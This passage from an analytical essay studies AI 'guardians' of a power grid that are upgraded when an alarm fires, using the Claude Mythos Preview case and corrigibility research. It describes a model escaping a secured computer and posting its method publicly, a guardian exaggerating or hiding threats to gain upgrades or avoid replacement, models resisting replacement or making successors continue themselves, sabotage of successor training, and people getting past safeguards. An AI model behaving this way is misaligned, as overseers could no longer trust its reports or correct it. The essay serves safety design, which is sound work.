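*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a hurried alignment effort in detail. In the "slowdown" ending of this fictional forecast, a leading company learns that its best AI is working against it. The company shuts the system down, returns to a weaker model, and brings in outside researchers, who build a series of more transparent successors. About six months later, they have an aligned superintelligence. This is fiction, so it isn't evidence that six months would be enough. The company can also get by with a weaker model for a while because the US government pools the country's computing power to protect the company's lead over a Chinese rival, whereas the grid operators would have to keep the attackers out the whole time.

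## Preparing a stronger system before the emergency

A guardian's operators can avoid most of the time pressure by building and checking a successor before an emergency. In the 60-day attack on the grid, this shortens two of the five steps in the response. Building takes a few hours instead of 30 days, because the operators only have to load the model onto its chips. They have also already done the 205 days of alignment work that lower the risk of misalignment to 2%, so only a retest of perhaps two days remains. Detection still takes 10.5 days, authorization two and action ten. The operators therefore need about 25 days' warning instead of 257. If they have only three days after the alarm, they could spend a few hours on authorization and one day on the retest, which would leave the successor more than a day to find the flaw.

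### Locking the successor away

Once the engineers have built and tested the successor, the operators could encrypt its parameters and store them on machines without a network connection. The storage itself can enforce a quorum. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key $K$ among five institutions so that any three can recover it. The operators choose random numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, which define the curve

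$$f(x) = K + a_1x + a_2x^2,$$

and give each institution one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore $K$, its value at $x = 0$. Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible $K$ there is a curve that passes through both. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that two points don't even narrow the range.)

To release the successor, three institutions supply their points, and the engineers decrypt the model, test it against the current attack and connect it to the grid. They also have to decrypt it for every routine retest, and it is easier to steal while it is decrypted. Frequent retests keep the evidence about the successor up to date but increase the risk of theft.

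### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest real example began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a finished model from general release and supplied it to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

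| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opened an early version to wide internal use |
| 7 April | It announced the model and Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | It added about 150 organizations to the first 50 or so |
| 9 June | It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the defenders |
| 12 June | It suspended both new models after a US government order |
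| 1 July | It restored public access to Fable 5 |
| 29 September | It reported that a freely downloadable model had similar abilities |

Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version was the first model to complete AISI's industrial-control simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

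In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because the partners had also started spending far more on the search.

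The case offers lessons about restraint, security and giving defenders a strong system, but not about growth triggered by a threat. No tripwire prompted Anthropic to act. It acted because its own model had become more capable, not because an attack had defeated existing defenses. People chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. The model was in regular use throughout.

### Theft

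Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a report that a few members of a private online chat got around the restriction and reached the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

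Far fewer people need access to a successor that stays switched off, so it should be easier to protect. But a thief who copied its parameters could run it indefinitely, because Anthropic could not cut off their access as it could for users of a model on its own systems.

The three-policy model gives a rough idea of how secure the storage has to be. Suppose a prepared successor arrives in time for 95% of real threats and has the 2% misalignment risk of a careful upgrade. With one false alarm per century, the expected number of failures is

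$$0.5(1 - 0.95 \times 0.98) + 0.02 \approx 0.055.$$

Preparing the successor in advance gives a 5% chance of failure over the century, compared with 21% when engineers build it during the emergency. However, someone could steal the stored system in any of those hundred years. Preparing it in advance is worse than building it in a hurry if the chance of a theft that leads to a disaster as bad as losing the grid exceeds about 0.19% a year, or one in 540.

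### A cap that depends on restraint

Once the successor exists, only the operators' own rules stop them from using it. A government might want to use it for spying, or a power company to save money on engineers.

Operators would also have good reason to switch on a prepared successor more often. In the same model, a hurried upgrade makes sense only if the chance of a real threat is above about 12%. With the prepared successor, that threshold is about 2%, so sensible operators would act on much weaker evidence. Even with five false alarms per century, the chance of failure would be only about 13%, provided that nobody steals the system and it returns to storage each time.

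Anthropic's restriction was voluntary, and the company stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it judged its new safeguards strong enough and released Fable 5.

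The release kept some restrictions. Anthropic explained that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers found no universal way around the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Still, Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough, and a guardian's operators probably should not make that decision alone.

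Outsiders can also take a reserve away from the people it is meant to protect. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do.

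Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 only after the government approved it on 26 June. If the grid operators had depended on it, their three-day emergency could have begun and ended while it was unavailable. The operators would need to settle in advance which authorities can block a release and who can overrule them within hours.

### How quickly a reserve ages

A stored system stays the same while attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A successor that starts with four times an attacker's ability would lose that lead in about nine months if the attacker improved at this pace.

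Attackers can run freely downloadable models without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Anthropic's head start lasted about that long. Less than six months after the April announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the model also did well in an outside test by the security firm Irregular. It completed three of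 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models did better.

OpenAI shortened the head start in a different way by making GPT-5.5 generally available. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later explained that such comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and the version the defenders received was much better at exploiting flaws.

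These gaps are close to the time that careful checking takes. At the pace assumed earlier, alignment work would take 205 days, or almost seven months. A successor that matched the world's best systems when its training ended could finish its checks just as attackers became able to download an equally capable system. It might still be far stronger than the capped guardian, but the operators would have to start on its replacement before putting it into storage.

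### Testing a system that nobody uses

Mythos Preview's 24-hour alignment review shows why it is hard to trust a stronger system that is kept switched off until an emergency. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen quick assessments and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. They missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic discovered only when staff used the model for real work under monitoring.

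In one later test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded and, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training in response. Anthropic concluded that the model had mostly been taking reckless shortcuts on its tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

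More time would have helped with only some of this. Anthropic explained that it has difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests, and that many of the worst behaviors are rare. A successor defending the grid would work in such sessions, and if it stayed off until the emergency, its first real use would be its most dangerous.

The operators could instead give the guardian's successor supervised work in calm conditions. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", which means arranging access to AI hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. In one of its schemes, a government or company keeps tight control of a very capable system and uses it to run practice attacks on other organizations. The successor could attack copies of the grid's software in this way, which would test the successor and reveal flaws for the everyday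 guardian to repair.

The same proposal warns of an "offensive overhang" if developers deny such skills to all defenders while attackers get similar ones elsewhere. Leaving the successor completely unused for years would create this problem for the grid.

### Did the head start help defenders?

By June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and repairing them as the new bottleneck. The benefit also varied by project. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

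The repair problem grew over the following months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. The number that needed urgent repair grew much less. In the same month, Microsoft's online office software was down for almost 24 hours because of a bug introduced in a July update. Other large American systems also failed within days, mostly while someone was changing or fixing them, and none of the affected organizations reported an attack.

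For the grid operators, then, a prepared successor does little to shorten the action step. It might write 500 repairs in an hour, but engineers would still have to check that installing them wouldn't cause a blackout. Using the successor's skills before an emergency, as the Glasswing partners did, gives people time for those checks. Each repair also removes one way an attack could exceed the guardian's ability.

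### Storing less than a whole system

The operators could reduce the danger of theft by preparing only part of what they need. The table takes its times for detection, authorization and action from the 60-day attack, and allows two days to retest anything already built. A model newly trained from a tested recipe would take 30 days to build and perhaps four weeks to check, about as long as OpenAI spent checking Astra.

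| What the operators store | Warning needed | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 257 days | Nothing |
| Alignment tests and monitors | Less than 257 days, by an unknown amount | Advance knowledge of the tests |
| A tested training recipe | About 80 days | Instructions, useful only with enough chips |
| Reserved computing power | About 25 days, if the threat is within the guardian's reach | Very little |
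| A small step above the cap | About 25 days, if the step is big enough | A slightly stronger guardian |
| A complete successor | About 25 days | The strongest system |

A training recipe resembles a vaccine platform, a method of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new disease. Years of earlier work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses let Moderna design its Covid-19 vaccine in two days, but the vaccine still needed its own trials. By contrast, regulators know seasonal flu vaccines so well that manufacturers can usually change the strains each year without a new trial of effectiveness. Engineers would probably have to train many successors with one recipe, and see how each behaved, before anyone could justify a similar shortcut for a guardian.

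Computing power is the safest thing to hold in reserve, and its owners could rent out the chips in years without an emergency if they could reclaim them within hours. The reserve helps only when more computation is enough to meet the threat.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest another arrangement, in which the everyday guardian and its successor are the same model and a filter blocks the more dangerous skills. The operators could remove the filter in minutes, and everyday use would provide years of evidence about the model's behavior. But that evidence wouldn't cover the blocked skills, which are the ones needed in an emergency. Anyone who got past the filter would also have the successor, without needing a key from three institutions.

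A series of small steps may be the best compromise. The operators could prepare versions with two, four and eight times the guardian's ability, checking each one before building the next. They would then switch on the weakest version that could handle the threat, though they would have to guess which one that was. Under a short deadline, they could retest the two most likely versions in parallel, so that a wrong guess would not add another two days.

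## How the trigger can be manipulated

The detection estimates covered only accidental errors by the tripwire. But once an alarm can unlock a stronger guardian, several parties have a reason to trigger or suppress it. The guardian might trigger it to gain abilities, or suppress it to avoid being replaced by a successor. Attackers might suppress it to avoid a stronger opponent, or trigger it to rush the operators into building a badly aligned one. An official who wants a more powerful system could get it by declaring an emergency.

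### A guardian that gains from growing

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that a sufficiently powerful system with almost any goal will try to improve its own software and hardware, because improvements help with everything it does afterwards. If its makers block access to its code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to do what it can't do itself. A capped guardian may have an easier way around the barrier, because its operators have already built a trigger that permits it to grow.

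Suppose that, by the guardian's own goals, a future with an upgrade is worth 10 and a future at the cap is worth 6. If the chance of an upgrade is $p$, the guardian expects

$$10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p.$$

If the guardian reports honestly, there is a 0.05 chance that the alarm goes off and the guardian is upgraded. It could raise that chance to 0.30 by exaggerating ambiguous evidence. If an upgrade is worth 4 to the guardian, this raises its expected gain by 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. If the effort and the risk of discovery reduce that gain by 0.5, the guardian is still better off by 0.5 than if it had reported honestly.

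This can happen even if the guardian's goals are good. It may value an upgrade at 10 only because a stronger guardian would protect the grid better. Its operators might value the upgrade much less because they worry more about misalignment.

Current models don't show a uniform drive to improve themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, each of six models could rewrite its own standing instructions and decide when to stop. Both Claude models chose to stop in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11%. xAI's Grok-4 generally stopped when told to do as it liked or make itself happier, but not when told to make itself better. Rewriting instructions adds little capability, so the experiment can't show how a model would respond to an offer of ten times its computing power, but it suggests that operators should be careful about telling a guardian to keep improving.

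### Cancelling the gain

One way to remove the motive is utility indifference, which adjusts an AI's goals so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an imaginary AI surrounded by explosives, with a person holding the detonator. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but Armstrong's correction removes that reason by making the AI value an explosion as much as no explosion.

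If the event happens, the AI values the outcome at

$$v = u - U_1 + U_0,$$

where $u$ is its original value, $U_1$ is the average value of futures in which the event happens, and $U_0$ is the average value of futures in which it doesn't. For the guardian, the event is an upgrade and the correction is −10 + 6 = −4. A future with an upgrade then counts as 6, the same as one without.

| | Honest report | Exaggerated report |
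|---|---|---|
| Chance of an upgrade | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Expected value without the correction | 6.2 | 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7 |
| Expected value with the correction | 6.0 | 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5 |

The correction only has to be roughly right if the AI must give up a lot to manipulate the trigger. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a similar problem with an AI's shutdown button. If the AI values shutdown too highly, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, and if it values shutdown too little, it has a reason to stop them. For the guardian, if the operators subtract only 1, an upgrade counts as 9 and the guardian still gains by exaggerating. If they subtract 7, an upgrade counts as 3. The guardian would then gain 0.75 by lowering the chance of an alarm from 0.30 to 0.05, so it would give up 0.5 to hide a real threat.

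The correction would also be difficult in practice because nobody writes down a language model's goals as a list of values. Engineers could only approximate the correction through training and then test whether it had worked.

Even a perfect correction gives an indifferent guardian no reason to maintain a sensor whose only use is to alert the operators that a threat is beyond its ability. Soares and colleagues proved that their indifferent agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep its shutdown behavior intact. Similarly, the guardian would maintain the sensors it needs for its own repairs, but if a software change saved a little computing time and broke the alert sensor's connection, it would make the change. Its goal of protecting the grid wouldn't stop it, because the correction cancels exactly the benefit that an upgrade would bring to the grid.

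The version that Soares and colleagues studied also gives an agent a reason to "manage the news". The agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it can gain by getting someone to press it whenever things go badly. Suppose half of all years at the cap are worth 8 to the guardian and half are worth 4, for an average of 6. If the guardian sets off the alarm in every bad year, every year without an alarm is worth 8, and the correction credits the guardian with 8 for the bad years too.

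Armstrong's original version avoids this because its event is random, ideally a quantum measurement. The operators could do the same by using a random draw to release the upgrade after 99 of every 100 alarms they accept. The correction would then compare release with refusal after the same alarm, so a bad year would count as 4 whether or not the guardian raised the alarm. However, one real emergency in a hundred would get no upgrade.

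Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare utility indifference with a later method called causal indifference. Under causal indifference, the agent prepares both for receiving an instruction and for not receiving it, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to stay able to obey, but no reason to keep people properly informed, which is what a tripwire needs most. They also set out a strict standard for agents that people can shut down, and point out that an agent could meet it and still manipulate people about other matters. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A guardian that always obeys its off switch could still be dishonest about its need to grow.

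*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a newer method that scores each action by what it would be worth if the agent refused all changes to its goals, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid toward a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. When the agent is simply rewarded for accepting requests, it loops back to trigger them. With the new scoring, it goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes.

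Hudson mentions that an agent may welcome a change that also affects its capabilities, and suggests scoring such actions by whichever is better, accepting the change or refusing it. For a guardian, this would bring back the original problem, because exaggerating would again score 6.7 against 6.2 for honesty. Operators should instead score the guardian as if it refused every upgrade, although it would then have no reason to spend effort on a warning either.

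*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that manipulation is a less serious problem when an AI's goal is its own shutdown. The argument is less plausible for a guardian, because a guardian that tricks people into upgrading it ends up stronger rather than switched off. Armstrong also warned that indifference needs great care in an AI that improves itself. After every upgrade, the operators would have to check that the correction had survived and recalculate it for the guardian's new abilities.

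### Finding motives in a diagram

Operators can look for such motives before they build anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's decision, through the things it affects, to the score it tries to maximize. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its decision through that thing to its score. For the grid guardian, one such path is

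$$\text{report} \rightarrow \text{alarm} \rightarrow \text{upgrade} \rightarrow \text{future safety of the grid}.$$

The alarm is on the path, so the guardian may have a motive to influence it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may earn more reward by changing users' opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, so that changing their opinions would not increase its reward. Similarly, the guardian's engineers could use a separate model to estimate how well the grid would have done under a capped guardian, and base the reward on that estimate so that an upgrade would not increase it.

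The method shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and it requires knowing what causes what. Engineers know how they score a guardian in training but much less about the goals it has learned, so a diagram based on the score might show no incentive even if the guardian has one.

### A guardian that avoids growing

Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to be cautious, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals would, by its present goals, spoil its whole future. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, builds a much stronger argument on this point. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, a less capable AI has reason to fear it too. (Salib uses "fear" as shorthand for how such an AI would act.)

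An AI might try to protect itself by giving its successor the same formal objective. Salib thinks this would fail, because an AI can learn a goal that was only correlated with its objective in training. In his example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The first AI would consider the successor a dangerous failure, even though it makes more paper clips.

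Whether an AI chooses to grow depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that a stronger system could be a threat, and aligning that system. Salib argues that recognizing the threat is easiest and alignment is hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. The most likely AI would therefore know how to improve itself but also know that it couldn't do so safely. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human ability if the AIs had any say in it.

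AI systems might also try to stop people from building better ones. Salib suggests they could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results. The systems would have an additional motive, since people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one.

A guardian might understate a threat rather than exaggerate it, for example by describing a serious attack as routine. It might also help train its successor while secretly sabotaging the training.

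Salib's argument applies mainly to retraining and new models. He considers faster hardware relatively low-risk. Exact copies would share the AI's goals, though they could become competitors if each valued only its own achievements. An AI that had solved alignment would have no reason to avoid improving itself, and people might keep making AI more capable whatever the AI did.

The same guardian might therefore exaggerate a threat that would get it more computing time and hide one that would lead to its replacement. The operators could check for this by showing it the same simulated attack twice, telling it once that they plan to respond with extra computing time and once that they plan to replace it with a successor, and comparing its reports.

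Salib's conclusion also depends on what an AI treats as its own survival, and Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that training can change this. They trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, goal, preferences or whole family of models. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve their own shutdown and replacement.

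Models that had learned to identify with their preferences approved an identical replacement in 84% of responses and an unrelated one in 13%. The original models approved the identical replacement in 47% and the unrelated one in 58%. In another scenario, each model had to configure a more capable successor it had built. The original models made the successor follow the operator in 96% of responses. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41% to 46%. In another 43% to 48%, they made the successor a continuation of themselves, against the operator's instruction.

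These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model acted on them. But they suggest that a guardian might welcome the upgrade because it expects to shape the result, a danger that Salib's argument leaves out. They also suggest that a guardian might resist a successor from another company more than one from its own model family.

### Attackers who know the threshold

On the earlier figures, the guardian could handle 14-hour tasks, and its tripwire went off when the estimated difficulty of an attack passed 4.5 hours. Attackers who know this can keep every attack at 4 hours to avoid setting it off. This is partly good news, because the margin is wide enough that the guardian can probably defeat each attack that stays below the threshold.

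Attackers can still do harm by attacking often. The running score described earlier adds 0.69 for each bad day and subtracts 0.29 for each good one, so two bad days and five good ones leave it almost unchanged. An attacker who could see how each day had gone could therefore hold the grid at an average of two bad days a week, or 104 a year instead of the ordinary 73, without ever setting off the alarm.

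A second, cumulative counter would catch this. If an alarm also went off after 96 bad days in a year, the attacker would trigger it after about eleven months, while chance alone would trigger it only about once in several centuries. An attacker who knew about both counters could still cause about 23 extra bad days a year. Cumulative counting probably works best for losses that last, such as stolen passwords or machines the attacker still controls, because many small losses of this kind can add up to a large one.

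Attackers may also hide their full ability and then jump suddenly to much stronger attacks, because the tripwire measures only the attacks they choose to show. If they can already manage 14-hour attacks and improve at the rate that AISI estimated for the best models, they will reach 28-hour attacks in less than five months, and they can show only 4-hour ones until then. If the cap is public, they also know how strong they must become before they strike. No choice of threshold solves this, but the operators could occasionally raise the guardian's everyday ability without announcing it, so that attackers never know how strong they need to be.

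Other attackers may want the alarm to go off. In the three-policy model, a rushed upgrade has a 10% chance of misalignment, so an attacker who faked one convincing threat a year for ten years would have a 65% chance of producing at least one misaligned guardian. If each upgrade used a prepared successor, with a 2% chance of misalignment, the chance over ten years would be 18%. Engineers may also train the new guardian on records of the attack, which would let the attacker choose some of its training material. The attacker could also watch the stronger guardian at work and learn how to beat it.

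Randomizing the threshold makes it harder for attackers to stay just below it. Suppose the operators pick a new threshold at random between 3 and 6 hours each month. An attack at 4.4 hours, which a fixed threshold of 4.5 hours would never catch, now has a 47% chance of setting off the alarm in any month and an 85% chance over three months. To be sure of avoiding the alarm, attackers have to stay below 3 hours. But randomizing also helps people who want to set off the alarm, because in some months a faked threat of 3.5 hours will be enough.

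### Emergencies declared as a pretext

Sometimes the people in charge want the stronger system and need a threat to justify it. On 12 June 1975, an Indian court found the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice and barred her from elected office for six years. Thirteen days later the president, on her advice, declared an emergency because of "internal disturbance". Her cabinet learned of it the next morning. During the 21-month emergency, the government jailed opponents and censored the press.

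In 1978 India's Parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, and required the cabinet to give its decision to the president in writing. A guardian's rules could likewise use narrower wording for the trigger. "The guardian's repairs have failed against this attack program on an isolated test system" is much harder to stretch than "a serious threat to the grid", which could describe almost any period of trouble.

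A specific rule helps less if officials choose the evidence. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked them. The attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress authorized military force three days later, with only two senators voting against it. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the agency had passed on mainly the intercepted messages that supported the report and left out most of the others.

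The officials can also manipulate the trigger without inventing a threat, by making the guardian look weak. When tested on a small token budget, a guardian that can handle 14-hour tasks may appear to manage only 2-hour ones. A 7-hour attack would then seem to have a 90% chance of exceeding its ability, instead of 24%, even though every number in the officials' report could be accurate. To prevent this, outside testers should set the test conditions before any alarm.

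AI companies' argument that a rival will go ahead anyway is a milder version of this. Salib thinks American companies have a point when they say it about Chinese competitors. A pretext is hard to identify because the threat is often real, though it may be too small to justify what the official already wanted to do.

Everitt and colleagues' test was designed for machines, but it also works for officials. If a path runs from someone's decision, through the alarm, to something they want, they may have a motive to misuse the alarm. In an emergency, a consul of the Roman Republic named the dictator, and by custom he chose someone else, which broke this path. A guardian's rules could likewise bar anyone who helps declare the emergency from directing or profiting from the stronger system. Two people could still cooperate to misuse the alarm, but they would have to trust each other.

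### Remedies that conflict

| Remedy | Effect on the guardian | Effect on attackers | Effect on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider safety margin | It has to exaggerate less | They must keep attacks weaker, but can fake a threat more easily | They can find a pretext more easily |
| A secret threshold | It can't aim its reports at a known number | They can't stay just below a known number | They can declare an emergency that nobody can check |
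| An automatic trigger | One successful lie is enough | One successful fake is enough, but delay no longer helps a sudden attack | They can't declare an emergency at will |
| Utility indifference | It has no motive to exaggerate | They benefit if it neglects its warning sensors | They face no contradiction from it if they invent a threat |

Secrecy is probably the easiest of these conflicts to reduce. Each month the operators could combine the secret threshold with a long random number and publish a digital fingerprint of the two. Attackers would learn nothing useful from the fingerprint. After an alarm, the operators would reveal both numbers, and anyone could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had since changed the threshold to trigger the alarm.

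Independent sensors make the operators less dependent on the guardian's reports, but an indifferent guardian has no reason to maintain the sensors, so people have to do it. If any one of three sensors can set off the alarm, an attacker can fake a threat by fooling only one, while if all three must agree, an attacker can hide a threat by disabling only one. Requiring two of three means that either kind of attacker has to defeat two.

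The operators can also reduce what anyone gains by manipulating the alarm. Suppose an alarm at first unlocks only a day of extra computing time, which the guardian values at 6.5 instead of 10. The guardian then gains about 0.13 by exaggerating and still loses 0.5. An official who manipulates the alarm gets little extra power, and someone who fakes a threat provokes an upgrade that carries little risk of misalignment. An attacker who strikes suddenly would benefit from the slower start, unless engineers began testing a prepared successor on isolated machines as soon as the alarm went off.

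## Returning to the cap after the threat has passed

Once the grid is safe, the operators have to bring the guardian back under its cap. If they never do, growth on demand adds up to steady growth, but in rushed steps, most of them in response to false alarms.

The three-policy model assumed that the guardian returns to its cap after every alarm. If each upgrade lasts four weeks, the guardian spends about six weeks of the century above its cap. If upgrades are permanent, it spends about 48 years there on average. If a stronger guardian also has a 0.5% chance per year of doing catastrophic harm just by running, the extra years raise the chance of failure over the century from 21% to about 38%, almost as high as with a fixed cap. This somewhat overstates the harm, because a guardian that stayed strong would also stop some later threats without another rushed upgrade.

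### What a reversal leaves behind

Each way of growing needs its own reversal, and each leaves something behind.

| What grew | What the operators do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Restore the old limit | Notes, plans and software from the longer runs |
| Copies | Shut them down and erase them | A copy on a machine that nobody checked |
| Tools and permissions | Withdraw access and replace passwords and keys | Changes to the grid, and accounts the guardian created |
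| The model | Restore the old one | The stronger model's parameters, which someone could steal or restart |

Restoring an old model can be quick. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and began withdrawing it three days later. Reviewing the changes a stronger guardian has made to a power grid's software can take longer. If it made 2,000 changes and engineers can check 50 a day, they need 40 days to find out which are safe to keep. They can't undo all of them, because some are the repairs that stopped the attack.

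Discoveries made during the emergency are the hardest thing to take back. A description of a security flaw helps the capped guardian look for it on every machine, but it would help a thief just as much. Anyone who bought thousands of chips for the emergency will also be tempted to use them afterwards. Renting the chips would avoid this.

Dependence on the stronger guardian may build up unnoticed. The guardian might reorganize the grid's defenses in a way that only it can maintain, or the power company might let go of engineers whose work the guardian has taken over. The operators could then restore the old guardian in minutes, but it might no longer be able to do its old job.

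### Knowing when the threat is over

A quiet grid is weak evidence that the attackers have gone. They may be waiting, or still attacking but failing. With a stronger guardian, the share of bad days could fall from 40% back to the ordinary 20% whether or not the threat remained, so even a long run of good days wouldn't show that the capped guardian could cope.

The stronger guardian may be the only one that understands the attack, so it is the obvious one to ask about returning to the cap, but it has a stake in the decision. The operators could learn more by putting the capped guardian back in charge of one region that they can disconnect from the rest. If the threat has gone, they would need about 33 days of results, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence that the capped guardian can cope. Trials in five similar regions could take about a week but would expose more of the grid.

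Attackers who noticed the trial could leave those regions alone until the weaker, capped guardian was protecting the whole grid again. So the operators should also test the capped guardian against the recorded attack on an isolated copy of the grid's software. If the guardian fails that test, it isn't ready, even if the real grid has had no further attacks.

### Whether the guardian would accept less ability

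A guardian that gains from an upgrade loses the same amount when it returns to the cap, and the upgrade makes it better able to prevent that loss. Making a guardian indifferent to being upgraded doesn't automatically make it indifferent to being reduced, so engineers would need a second correction.

There is little direct evidence on how current models would respond to being replaced by a weaker, earlier version. Hao and Ho asked models to approve replacements, but those were either identical to the model or unrelated to it.

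A guardian with good goals could also object to returning to the cap because it expects the weaker version to protect people less well, and it may be right. Operators would struggle to tell this objection from a self-serving one.

Operators could avoid needing the stronger guardian's cooperation by running it as a separate, temporary system while the capped guardian stays on duty. To return to the cap, they would switch off the temporary system. This wouldn't help if the stronger guardian had already copied itself elsewhere, but running both systems would give the capped guardian continued practice and reduce dependence on the stronger one.

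### The case for staying stronger

There are good reasons not to return to the old cap. A real emergency shows that it was too low for at least one threat. Other attackers may learn the method, and all attackers may keep improving. If the guardian returns to the old cap, the operators could face the same emergency again within months.

How much one emergency should raise the estimated threat rate depends on how certain the estimate was before. Suppose the estimate of 0.5 threats per century is as uncertain as one based on a single threat in 200 years. If a real threat arrives in the guardian's first ten years, the record becomes two in 210 years, or 0.95 per century. Another in the next ten years would make it three in 220, or about 1.4 per century. In the three-policy model, steady growth became safer than growth on demand above about 1.1 threats per century, so on these numbers it would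 take both emergencies to justify abandoning growth on demand.

When the capped guardian returns, it can use what the stronger one discovered. The old cap may be high enough again if the attack relied on a single flaw that engineers have since fixed everywhere, but probably not if the attackers can keep finding new flaws of the same kind.

Even when a higher cap is justified, the emergency guardian is a poor choice of system to run at that level. Engineers built it in a hurry, and it had a 10% chance of being misaligned. Suppose half of all misaligned guardians would reveal themselves during the emergency. One that saved the grid without incident would still have about a 5% chance of being misaligned, compared with 2% for a careful upgrade. The operators would do better to return to the old guardian, with the new repairs, while engineers build its replacement properly. If the old guardian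 would lose the grid in the meantime, they may have to keep running the emergency guardian under close watch until the replacement is ready.

### Emergency powers that outlast emergencies

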